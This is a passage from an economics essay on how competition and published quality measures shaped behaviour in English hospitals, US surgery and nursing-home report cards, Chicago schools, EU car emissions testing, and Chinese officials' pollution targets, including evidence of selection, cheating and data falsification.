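The economists answered that this makes heart attacks a good test. A hospital that competes for planned patients might look better only because healthier people have started to choose it, but it can't attract healthier heart-attack patients in the same way. Deaths are also hard to disguise. Survival depends on quick, competent work by the emergency department and on equipment that other patients also use, so the economists treated heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital was running.

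Cooper and colleagues propose that management links planned and emergency care. They cite a study by Bloom and others, who scored English hospitals on how well their managers ran operations, tracked performance, set targets and rewarded staff. Hospitals with more rivals scored higher, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower. To test whether competition itself improved management, Bloom's team used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in politically marginal areas, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run.

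Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, was not convinced that the link had been explained. The case for using heart-attack mortality as a general marker rested mostly on modest correlations. Cooper and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between a hospital's heart-attack mortality and its overall mortality, so one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. Gaynor and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.2, which lowers that share to about 4%.

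Mordoh also went back to a 1987 American study in which doctors judged from patients' records which deaths were preventable. Hospitals with unexpectedly high death rates had more preventable deaths from pneumonia and stroke, but not from heart attacks. Cooper and colleagues had cited this study in support of their measure in a working paper, but not in the published article. A critic on the Health Foundation's blog objected to two further assumptions, that heart attacks are easy to identify in hospital records and that statistical adjustment removes the differences between patients. The critic thought competition might at best have had a marginal benefit, too little to warrant a title like *Death by Market Power*.

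The explanations for the two periods also make different assumptions about heart-attack care. The first treats it as a substitute for the work that buyers reward, so that it suffers when hospitals try to shorten waits, while the second treats it as a complement, which improves when managers run the whole hospital better to attract hip patients. Both could be true, since a hospital pressed to cut its prices in the 1990s had to save money somewhere, whereas NHS spending rose sharply in the years around the reform of the 2000s. But without independent evidence of whether heart-attack care was a substitute or a complement in each period, almost any result for heart attacks can be made to fit the theory afterwards.

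### What happened to planned operations

Later research weakened the case for the second reform. Moscelli and colleagues (2018) extended the data to 2010 and added patients with strokes and broken hips. They distinguished between types of heart attack, whose death rates differ considerably. They also let the effect of patients' characteristics change over time, partly because the new payment system might have changed how hospitals recorded illness. They still estimated that the reform reduced heart-attack deaths, but the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither was the effect on stroke deaths.

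The death rate after a broken hip did fall, by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 3.5 per cent, though the margin of error included falls close to zero. A spillover from planned care is most plausible here, because surgeons usually treat a broken hip by replacing it, in the same department that does planned replacements and often with the same staff.

Competition seems to have made planned hip and knee replacements worse, even though hospitals were competing for exactly those patients. According to Moscelli and colleagues, Skellern found in 2017 that competition led to smaller health improvements for these patients, based on their own reports before and after surgery. Such reports did not exist before the reform, so they cannot be used to compare quality before and after it, as was done for heart attacks. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*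 (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) did compare the two periods, and allowed for sicker patients choosing different hospitals once they could. It found that after the reform, public hospitals with more rivals lowered the quality of hip and knee replacements, made patients wait longer for them, and sent patients home sooner.

The likely reason is the level of the price. Suppose the government pays £6,000 for a hip replacement. If one more operation costs the hospital £5,000, it gains £1,000 from each extra patient its reputation attracts. If the operation costs £7,000, the hospital loses £1,000 on each of those patients and is better off when some go elsewhere. Patients leave more readily when there are more rivals, so competition strengthens whichever incentive the price creates. *Effects of market structure and patient choice on hospital quality*, an earlier version of the research,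 found that quality fell for hip and knee replacements but not for coronary bypass surgery, and suggests that hospitals were making a larger loss on hips and knees. In California, heart-attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, died more often in competitive areas, and American researchers similarly argued that Medicare was paying hospitals too little to treat them.

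The early conclusion that hospital competition at fixed prices saves lives looks overstated. It rests mainly on patients hospitals were not competing for, and a longer study of those patients left the effect uncertain. The findings on planned surgery are newer and cover only a few operations, but they concern the care the policy was meant to improve.

### Price, information or something else

The obvious difference between the reforms is that hospitals could win contracts by charging less in the 1990s, but not after 2006, when prices were fixed. Medicare in the United States also pays fixed prices, and most of the evidence there shows that fewer heart-attack patients die where hospitals compete. This gives some support to the view that price was what mattered.

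The information available to patients also changed, but perhaps less than it first appears. The government first published heart-attack death rates in 1999, so some figures were already public in the earlier of the two years the 2010 study compares. The website with more detailed figures opened only in 2007, the study's final year. If competition did reduce deaths by then, patients reading mortality tables probably contributed little. Family doctors may have mattered more. Cooper and colleagues point out that few people have the same hip replaced twice, but a doctor who refers patients regularly sees how they fare and can advise the next one. Doctors could make little use of this knowledge when contracts determined where patients were treated.

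Comparing the two reforms cannot separate these influences, because England never tried fixed prices without also giving patients a choice and more information, or price bargaining with public death rates. The second reform also came with much more money and, unlike the first, let successful hospitals keep their surpluses. Published death rates for American surgeons are better evidence of what information does by itself.

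The evidence for a competitive trap is weaker than the evidence for neglect. These studies compare averages across many hospitals, so they don't show what happened to a trust that protected its cardiac care in 1995 and let its waiting list grow. It may have lost contracts, or buyers may have been less demanding than its managers feared. Hospitals did not have to solve the problem among themselves, because the government had created the market and could remove price competition for all of them at once. But the government then had to choose the right price for every operation, and it may have set the price for hip and knee operations too low.

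## Report cards for surgeons, nursing homes and schools

American report cards show the effect of published information more clearly than the English hospital reforms do. A report card is a published score of a provider's quality, usually from a public body. Heart surgeons, nursing homes and schools have all had report cards, and each covered only part of their work.

A provider's score can rise because its work has improved, but also because staff have shifted effort from unmeasured work to measured work, because the provider has taken on easier patients or pupils, or because someone has falsified the records.

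### Bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In a coronary bypass operation, surgeons use a blood vessel from another part of the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after the operation in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

Raw death rates would penalise hospitals that take the sickest patients, so both states used risk adjustment, which corrects the rate for how ill the patients were beforehand. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) explains New York's method. The state records whether each patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, and uses them to predict that patient's chance of dying in hospital. If the predictions for one hospital's patients add up to six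 deaths but only four patients die, the hospital has had a third fewer deaths than expected. Its adjusted rate is therefore a third below the state average, or about 1.7 per cent if the average is 2.5 per cent.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives reasons why surgeons might still gain by turning sick patients away. A surgeon can see how severe a patient's diabetes is, while the records may show only that the patient has it. Weaker surgeons have a further reason, because the difference between good and bad surgeons is probably smaller on healthy patients. A weak surgeon who treats only healthy patients will therefore look almost as good as a strong one. All surgeons also have to worry about bad luck, since one more death raises the death rate by half for a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year and usually loses two. A bad year may also hurt a surgeon's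 reputation more than a good year helps it.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

### Did fewer patients die?

The death rate among patients who had the operation fell substantially. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, cites an influential study by Hannan and others, which found that New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. Good, middling and poor performers all improved. A study by Peterson and others, summarised by the federal health research agency AHRQ, found that between 1987 and 1992 deaths within 30 days fell by 33 per cent among New York's Medicare patients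 and by 19 per cent nationally, before any adjustment for risk. Older New Yorkers also became more likely to have the operation, which is evidence against the idea that surgeons were turning people away in large numbers.

New York may have improved for reasons unrelated to its report cards. Cutler and colleagues mention a study by Ghali and others, who found that deaths in Massachusetts, which had no report cards, fell by a similar amount from 1990 to 1992. All these comparisons also count only patients who had surgery, so if surgeons refuse the sickest people, the death rate falls even if nobody operates any better.

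Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed people who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery afterwards, since hospitals can't easily select these patients. They used Medicare records for older patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, about 1.8 million of them with heart attacks, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured illness by how much hospitals had spent on a patient in the previous year, so a fall in this spending means the patients were healthier to begin with.

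| Change in prior-year hospital spending per patient, 1990 to 1994 | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All other states | +0.1% | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with report cards. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year also rose there by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1 per cent, and all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. This would explain why Peterson and others found that access had improved.

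The sicker patients did worse. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by just over two percentage points, against an average of 9.4 per cent, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.82 percentage points in one version of the analysis but not detectably in another. Hospital spending rose for both groups. When the economists looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier researchers had, they too found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point, even though patients as a whole ended up slightly worse off.

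Some of the sorting was useful. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, took a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients, and their bypass patients did not become healthier, although bypass patients at other hospitals did. This also bears on the competitive trap, since teaching hospitals kept accepting difficult cases while other hospitals pulled back from them, though Dranove and colleagues do not show what the teaching hospitals lost by doing so.

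The harm is less certain than the selection. Only two states had these report cards, so other events there in the early 1990s could have affected the comparison. When the comparison was limited to neighbouring states, the results on heart failure held up but the rise in spending did not. It is also odd that sicker patients received less angioplasty (opening the artery with a balloon), since it was the obvious alternative to bypass surgery and these report cards did not cover it. The economists suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment. They also acknowledge that their data cover at most the first four years, and that publishing report cards may do more good once weak surgeons have left and others have improved.

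### What happened to hospitals with bad results

Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals over a longer period, from 1991 to 1999. The state flagged hospitals whose death rates were clearly above average. In the year after its first flag, a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of its usual number, and nearly all of those it lost were relatively healthy. Its risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent before the flag, and stayed lower for about three years.

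This is the best evidence that the report cards led to real improvement. A hospital can be flagged partly because of bad luck and then recover without changing anything, but the state published its figures two or three years late, so much of that recovery should have happened before the flag. The flagged hospitals also kept their high-risk patients, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to avoiding sicker patients. But if all of New York's hospitals had become more cautious about sick patients, comparing them with each other would not reveal it, so Dranove and colleagues could still be right.

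Little of the pressure on hospitals seems to have come from patients. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* describes research by Ashish Jha and a co-author on 31 New York hospitals between 1989 and 2002. Choosing a top performer greatly reduced a patient's risk of dying, but Jha said there was "no real evidence" that patients used the ratings to choose. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to stop doing the surgery. Cutler and colleagues also cite a case study of one hospital that improved after a bad report, apparently out of concern for its patients and its reputation. Reputation seems to have worked mostly through doctors and managers, who did not need to lose patients before they responded.

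A change in reporting might also help prevent selection. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because a heart attack patient would then stay in the hospital's figures even if a surgeon refused to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, though with cruder data. The economists found no robust sign that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients there, and heart failure became slightly less common among heart attack patients relative to other states.

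### Nursing homes and the unreported side of care

Families choosing a nursing home have even less information than bypass patients, and residents rarely move once they have settled in. In 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, began publishing comparable measures for each home, such as the share of residents who need help with daily activities. It started in six states and then expanded to the rest of the country.

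In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. Demand also became more sensitive to the reported measures. Lu found no evidence that homes cut staff or other inputs, so they appear to have redirected effort rather than simply reduced it. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted for tasks that compete for the same effort. Unlike the English hospital studies, Lu's study measures both the gains and the losses in quality within the same scheme.

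Lu used state inspections to observe what the report card left out, as she describes in a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* Inspectors check about 190 aspects of each home and issue a citation for any that fall below a minimum standard. Some of these aspects correspond to the published measures and others don't. States joined the scheme at different times, and inspectors visited homes on different dates, so she could compare homes before and after the change. Citations for aspects outside the report card were public but harder to find and compare, so a home could neglect an aspect of care even though inspectors had measured it.

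The companion paper also compares 1,035 nonprofit homes with 4,244 for-profit homes. The nonprofits had fewer citations overall, which fits the idea that they care more about their residents. But they shifted effort towards the reported measures as much as the for-profit homes did, like the prouder worker in the earlier illustration of multitask theory. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were, if anything, more likely to do worse on the unreported measures, perhaps because donors also look at published scores.

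Lu warns against concluding that care got worse overall. If the reported measures matter most to residents' health, shifting effort towards them may be a good use of limited staff time. The finding shows neglect in the strict sense, but a count of citations cannot measure how much residents lost by it.

### Stars, self-reporting and inspections

In 2008 CMS began rating nursing homes from one to five stars. According to *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), later research found that one-star homes lost market share, five-star homes gained it, and homes in competitive markets raised their standards. The stars also affected prices. *Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014) estimated that the prices the best-rated homes charged private customers rose by 3.0 to 7.2 per cent more than those of the worst-rated homes. Homes therefore had a financial reason to earn more stars, and they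 supplied some of the data used to rate them.

*Under pressure* (2019) called false reporting by nursing homes a "strong possibility", while acknowledging that it had no direct evidence. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites later studies, by Sanghavi and others and by Chen and others, that checked homes' reports against other records and found substantial underreporting nationally on at least some indicators. Sanghavi's team identified residents whom hospitals had treated for serious falls and found that homes had reported fewer than six in ten of these falls. Some of these omissions may be due to careless record-keeping rather than fraud, but either way, they make a home look safer in the ratings.

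CMS has responded mainly by relying less on what homes report. It now takes staffing figures from payroll records, though homes still supply most of the quality measures. In January 2023 it announced audits of schizophrenia diagnoses. Residents with that diagnosis do not count towards a home's published rate of antipsychotic drug use, so a home could lower its rate by giving the diagnosis to residents who were taking the drugs. CMS said it would reduce the ratings of homes whose records did not support the diagnoses. In 2025 it said it would also use insurance claims to calculate the rate. These changes make some kinds of misreporting harder, but homes had competed on the weaker figures for years before each one.

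Independent inspection does not remove the problem either. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes respond strongly to inspection on several central aspects of care, but that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The care given during an inspection may be real rather than falsified, but residents get it only briefly. A family that takes the rating as a description of ordinary life in the home will expect too much. The ratings still predict which homes are better, probably because good homes also perform better during inspections. A family can use the ratings to choose between two homes, but a regulator that wants to know whether care is good enough needs other evidence.

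### Cheating and the pass mark in Chicago

Schools face similar incentives, sometimes with more at stake for the staff. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* reports that teachers in California schools with large gains in test scores could qualify for up to $25,000 in merit pay. Elsewhere, whole school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools by combining two signs. One was an unexpected jump in a class's scores that vanished the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was a suspicious pattern, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' papers, as if somebody had filled them in afterwards. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The frequency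 of cheating seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they think rules with a sharp cut-off are especially likely to encourage it.

Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt test the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that the city retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision in spring 2002. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged for likely cheating, but held up in those where it had attributed large gains to good teaching. So some of the big improvements were real, but parents could not have identified them from the published scores alone.

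A sharp cut-off can also divert honest effort toward pupils near the pass mark. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. If the pass mark is 60, a teacher who spends a few spare hours helping a pupil who would otherwise score 57 may add one to the number who pass, but spending those hours on a pupil who would score 30 or 85 adds nothing to that number, even if the pupil learns a lot.

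Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010), using Chicago's results before and after the law and an earlier local reform. Pupils in the middle of the range gained on the reading and mathematics tests. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Since the middle gained and the weakest did not clearly lose, this is better described as a missed opportunity than as neglect. Who received the extra help seems to have depended on the standard. A school judged on every pupil's progress would have had a reason to give some of that help to the pupil on 30.

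### What do parents reward?

In these examples, teachers were responding mainly to officials. Parents might counteract that pressure if they could recognise good teaching and chose schools that offered it. But a school's average test score depends heavily on which pupils it admits. If one school admits children who would score 80 anywhere, and another raises its pupils' scores from 50 to 65, the second has taught its pupils more but still looks worse.

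In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2020), Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Jonathan Schellenberg and Christopher Walters compared how New York City families ranked high schools with estimates of how much each school itself improved its pupils' test scores, graduation and college attendance. Families preferred schools with high-achieving pupils. Among schools with similar pupils, the more effective ones were no more popular. Popular schools did tend to be more effective, because effective schools often had high-achieving pupils. But a school that improved its teaching without changing its intake could expect few extra applicants, and fewer than if it attracted stronger pupils. This gives schools the same reason to select pupils as surgeons had to select patients.

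Diether Beuermann, C. Kirabo Jackson, Laia Navarro-Sola and Francisco Pardo reached a more hopeful answer in *What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (2023). They studied secondary schools in Trinidad and Tobago, where they could follow pupils into later life. A school's effect on high-stakes test scores was only weakly related to its effect on outcomes such as crime, teenage motherhood and employment, so a ranking by test results would miss much of what schools do for their pupils. Parents favoured schools that raised test scores, even after accounting for who the other pupils were and how far away the school was. They also favoured schools that reduced crime and teenage births and increased later employment.

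The two studies cover different outcomes in different places. Families in New York may have valued benefits that nobody measured there, which would make them look less discerning than they were. Families in a small country may also know schools' reputations well, while families in New York have to compare hundreds of programmes. I don't think we can assume that either result holds elsewhere, but the Trinidad and Tobago study shows that parents can reward something that no league table reports.

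The New York result suggests that parents give little weight to how much a school teaches. If so, a head teacher who spent the spare hour on discussion instead of test practice would lose few families, provided the school kept attracting the same kind of pupils. The greater risk would come from officials who reward or punish schools for their scores, and they could reduce it by changing the rule for every school at once.

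## Governments that changed the measure in European car testing and Chinese growth targets

European car makers and Chinese local officials both competed on numbers set by a higher authority. The European Union (EU) judged cars by a laboratory test, and China's leaders judged local officials largely by economic growth. Each authority eventually changed its measure for all competitors at once, a remedy that schools and hospitals could not adopt on their own.

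### The laboratory and the road

Until 2017, the official fuel consumption of new European cars was measured by a test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a kind of treadmill, while instruments captured the exhaust (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*). The test produced the fuel figure on the showroom label, the car's carbon dioxide (CO2) rating and its readings for local pollutants.

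Car makers paid the firms that ran the tests, and the rules were loose. According to press and industry accounts, they removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. A maker could also tune an engine to run well at the exact speeds used in the test.

For about a decade, makers had only moderate reasons to do this. Then in 2007 the EU announced limits on CO2, which it passed into law in 2009 and began to enforce in 2012. Each maker had to bring the average rating of the cars it sold below a set level. If the makers had left their cars as they were, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 a car. Several countries also began to tax cars by their ratings.

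Reynaert and Sallee compared the ratings with fuel-card records from 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. Cars released at the end of the 1990s used about 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014 the gap was almost 55 per cent, and it had grown for all ten makes they compared. People who don't pay for their own fuel may drive wastefully, but that would explain a large gap better than a growing one. The gap still grew after they adjusted for the model, the season, the distance driven and the car's age, though adjusting for age made the growth somewhat smaller.

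They estimate that about 65 per cent of the improvement in official fuel economy after the rules were introduced was false. The rest was real, with consumption on the road falling from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014. This was therefore a missed opportunity rather than neglect in the strict sense.

### What honesty would have cost

Suppose two makers sell similar cars that emit 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre in an accurate test, and the limit is 120. The first prepares its test car so that it is rated at 120. To meet the limit without doing this, the second has to fit expensive technology or raise the price of its less efficient models so that customers buy smaller ones. Its cars end up more expensive, with a rating no better than its rival's.

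Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch market in 2007, with makers required to cut their average ratings by 5 per cent. A maker that stayed honest while all the others gamed the test lost 16 per cent of its profit, and a maker that gamed the test alone gained 38 per cent. Without the regulation, the loss was 10 per cent and the gain 20 per cent, so a rule meant to clean up cars also strengthened the incentive to game the test. The sizes of these effects depend on the model's omission of fines and legal costs for gaming, but the direction seems right.

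This is better evidence of a penalty for unilateral correction than anything in the hospital or school studies. It still doesn't establish a full competitive trap because, as Reynaert and Sallee point out, the industry as a whole may have done better by gaming the test. If all makers doctored their ratings, they all escaped an expensive rule, and whether they came out ahead depends on whether compliance would have cost more than the legal risks. When some German makers did reach an agreement about emissions, they agreed to limit how thoroughly they cleaned diesel exhaust.

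Buyers may have gained too. A false rating leads some people to choose the wrong car, which cost the average household €17 in the simulation. But makers that avoid the cost of complying can charge less, which saved the household €232. The net gain was about €215 per household, even assuming the ratings fooled buyers completely.

That sum leaves out the effect on the climate. Gaming raised average fuel use by about 6 per cent compared with honest compliance and increased the number of cars sold. The result for buyers also depends on honest compliance being expensive. If makers could have fitted fuel-saving technology for less than buyers were willing to pay for it, gaming left the average household €375 worse off.

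Customers were in no position to challenge the ratings. Reynaert and Sallee found almost no press coverage of the gap between rated and actual fuel consumption before late 2013. Some websites let drivers record their own consumption, but it varies so much with traffic and driving style that one driver could hardly tell whether the gap came from a manipulated rating or from driving conditions.

### How Volkswagen was caught

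Customers had even less reason to notice nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns at high temperatures and damage the lungs of people nearby. Europe's limit for diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014. That year the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, reported that a sample of new diesels emitted about seven times the limit, on average, when testers drove them on roads.

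The ICCT had also asked researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that at least a larger, more expensive car could comply. California's regulator followed up with its own tests, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and ran the exhaust cleaning fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

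The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Yet in 2016 it sold more cars than any other maker in the world. Damage to its reputation may have hurt it in some countries, but most of the punishment came from regulators and courts. The American authorities acted well before the European ones.

The EU had been preparing a road test before the scandal and introduced it for new models in September 2017. A tester fits portable instruments to the exhaust and drives on ordinary roads, where the maker can't predict every speed and stop. Cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel, and later about 1.5 times the limit. Even with this allowance, diesels approved under the new rules were much cleaner than earlier ones in roadside measurements.

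A car maker can have high emissions on the road without breaking the law. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims about 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. The judge rejected most of the main allegations, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). She interpreted an illegal "defeat device" as one with the intentional or impermissible purpose of making the exhaust cleaning work differently when it senses the test. The claimants' lawyers called this much narrower than the interpretation elsewhere in Europe and were considering an appeal. Changing the test affects both makers that use software like Volkswagen's and makers whose cars simply do worse outside the test conditions. If the ruling stands, a British court could punish the first group, but the second would be harder to punish.

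### Plug-in hybrids and the new fuel test

The road test covers local pollutants, while CO2 ratings still come from a laboratory. The EU began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, an ICCT report by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), compares the two cycles using German drivers' records of their fuel consumption. The gap between these records and the official figures was 4 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2001 and 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Under the new test it was 11 or 12 per cent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, and rising slowly.

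Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a device that records how much fuel they burn and how far they go. Data from about 8 million cars show a larger gap, of 18 per cent for 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023. The size of the gap depends on whose driving is measured, but on either figure the new test is a large improvement on the old one.

Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery or an engine, so their rating depends on a "utility factor", the share of their distance they are assumed to cover on electricity. A car that emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery would be rated at 32 grams if the formula assumed that it covered 80 per cent of its distance on electricity. If its owner seldom plugged it in and covered only 30 per cent that way, it would actually emit 112 grams.

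Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more CO2 than their official ratings, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or about five times the rating. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives newer figures, and although the group campaigns for stricter rules, it used official data from 220,000 cars. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road against 24 in the test, while ordinary petrol and diesel cars averaged 169. A maker could therefore lower its official average by selling plug-in hybrids that were only 14 per cent cleaner than the petrol and diesel cars they replaced.

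Díaz and colleagues estimate that average CO2 emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent in official figures between 2018 and 2023, compared with 15 per cent on the road. Nearly all of the real fall came from battery electric cars. Among cars with an engine, the official average fell by 16 per cent and the real one by 1 per cent. Plug-in hybrids account for only part of the difference between the official and real figures. Dornoff told the trade site electrive that the gap of about 20 per cent for conventional cars also matters, because they still make up most sales (*ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids*, 2026).

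Data from the cars themselves now show the discrepancy, so nobody needs to expose it. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and planned a further correction. Car makers lobbied against it, according to Transport & Environment. In November 2026 the Commission proposed delaying the correction until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, as Potter (2026) reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. From then on, it would regularly update the assumption using real driving data.

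The proposal is not yet final, because member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission says the delay will give carmakers time to invest in hybrids with a longer range, according to Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. A larger battery does let a car cover more of its owner's trips on electricity, but it saves no fuel if the owner doesn't charge the car. The formula already credits cars for charging that doesn't happen.

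### Promotion by growth

The Communist Party, rather than voters in competitive elections, decides whether Chinese mayors and provincial governors are promoted or removed. For decades it gave great weight to economic growth, which it could easily compare between places. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. They found that leaders whose provinces had stronger economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

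Clean air did little for an official's chances in such a contest. If a mayor closed a smoky steelworks and the city's growth fell from 10 per cent to 9, the city would slip down the ranking, while some of the benefit of cleaner air would go to places run by the mayor's rivals. An official who cared about pollution also had less room to act alone than a firm does, because each promotion filled a post that other officials wanted.

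Li (2010), however, in *Political Performance and Provincial Governors' Promotion in China from 1999 to 2007*, studied a later group of governors and concluded that the link between growth and promotion had limits. Li and Zhou's result is also an association, and able administrators might have raised growth but earned promotion by impressing their superiors in other ways. Still, officials would have felt pressure to raise growth as long as they believed it counted.

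In late 2005 China's central government made cutting sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from burning coal, the main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China Neither Fair nor Efficient* explains that superiors already reviewed officials every year and treated some targets as vetoes. Officials who repeatedly missed one could lose money, promotion or even their position, whatever else they had achieved.

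Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, asked whether officials would cut pollution under this system when doing so slowed growth. Using the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the English hospital studies, they found that the new criterion caused a significant fall in sulphur dioxide emissions. Officials had apparently been able to reduce pollution even before their careers depended on it.

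The change may also have altered the relationship between the two tasks. *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off* compares growth targets with fine-particle pollution in Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010. It argues that growth and a clean environment are normally substitutes for officials, but tend to become complements once officials are also evaluated on the environment. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effort the two tasks require determines that relationship, and the employer can't change it by paying differently. If the finding is right, mayors had some freedom to look for less polluting kinds of growth, but used it only when they were rewarded for doing so.

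### Blue-sky days

Rewarding officials for clean air gave them a reason to falsify pollution readings. In 2000 China began to publish a daily air pollution index for major cities, based on readings the cities reported themselves, and called any day with an index of 100 or less a blue-sky day. From 2003, a city needed blue-sky days at least 80 per cent of the time to qualify as a "model city" for environmental protection, according to Chen, Jin and colleagues in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*. In 2007 the requirement rose to 85 per cent, or 311 days a year.

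Cities got full credit for a day with a pollution reading of 100 but none for a day at 101. A similarly sharp cut-off encouraged cheating in Chicago's schools. Actual air quality should not cluster on either side of the line, so an honest city should report about as many days just above it as just below. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, checked readings from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious jump at the line in about half of the cities. The doubtful readings tended to fall on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. This test detects only cheating near the line, so it would miss a city that slightly lowered every reading.

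In 2012 China's environment ministry announced a network of automatic monitors that would send readings directly to Beijing and the public. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the dates when each city switched over. The study covers 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. The air should not have changed the day a city changed its equipment, so any sudden jump in the readings would point to earlier under-reporting.

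Reported levels of PM10, the particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed at that level. Greenstone and colleagues also report that satellite measurements showed no change in the air, so a sudden run of bad weather is unlikely to explain the rise. Heavily polluted cities were more likely to have under-reported their pollution, and richer cities were less likely.

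The false readings had themselves harmed residents. After the switch, online searches for face masks tripled and those for air filters rose by 20 per cent, which suggests that people had taken too few precautions because they thought the air was cleaner than it was. Residents got nothing in return, unlike a car buyer who pays a little less because of a false rating.

Automatic monitors were harder to cheat, but officials still tampered with them. In October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the detectors, among other sabotage, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December the country's top court and prosecutors made such tampering a crime. Caixin Global also described a new trade of consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions data. The pressure may also have affected company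 accounts, since *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* reports evidence that the monitoring programme conflicted with honest reporting of profits.

### What the repairs needed

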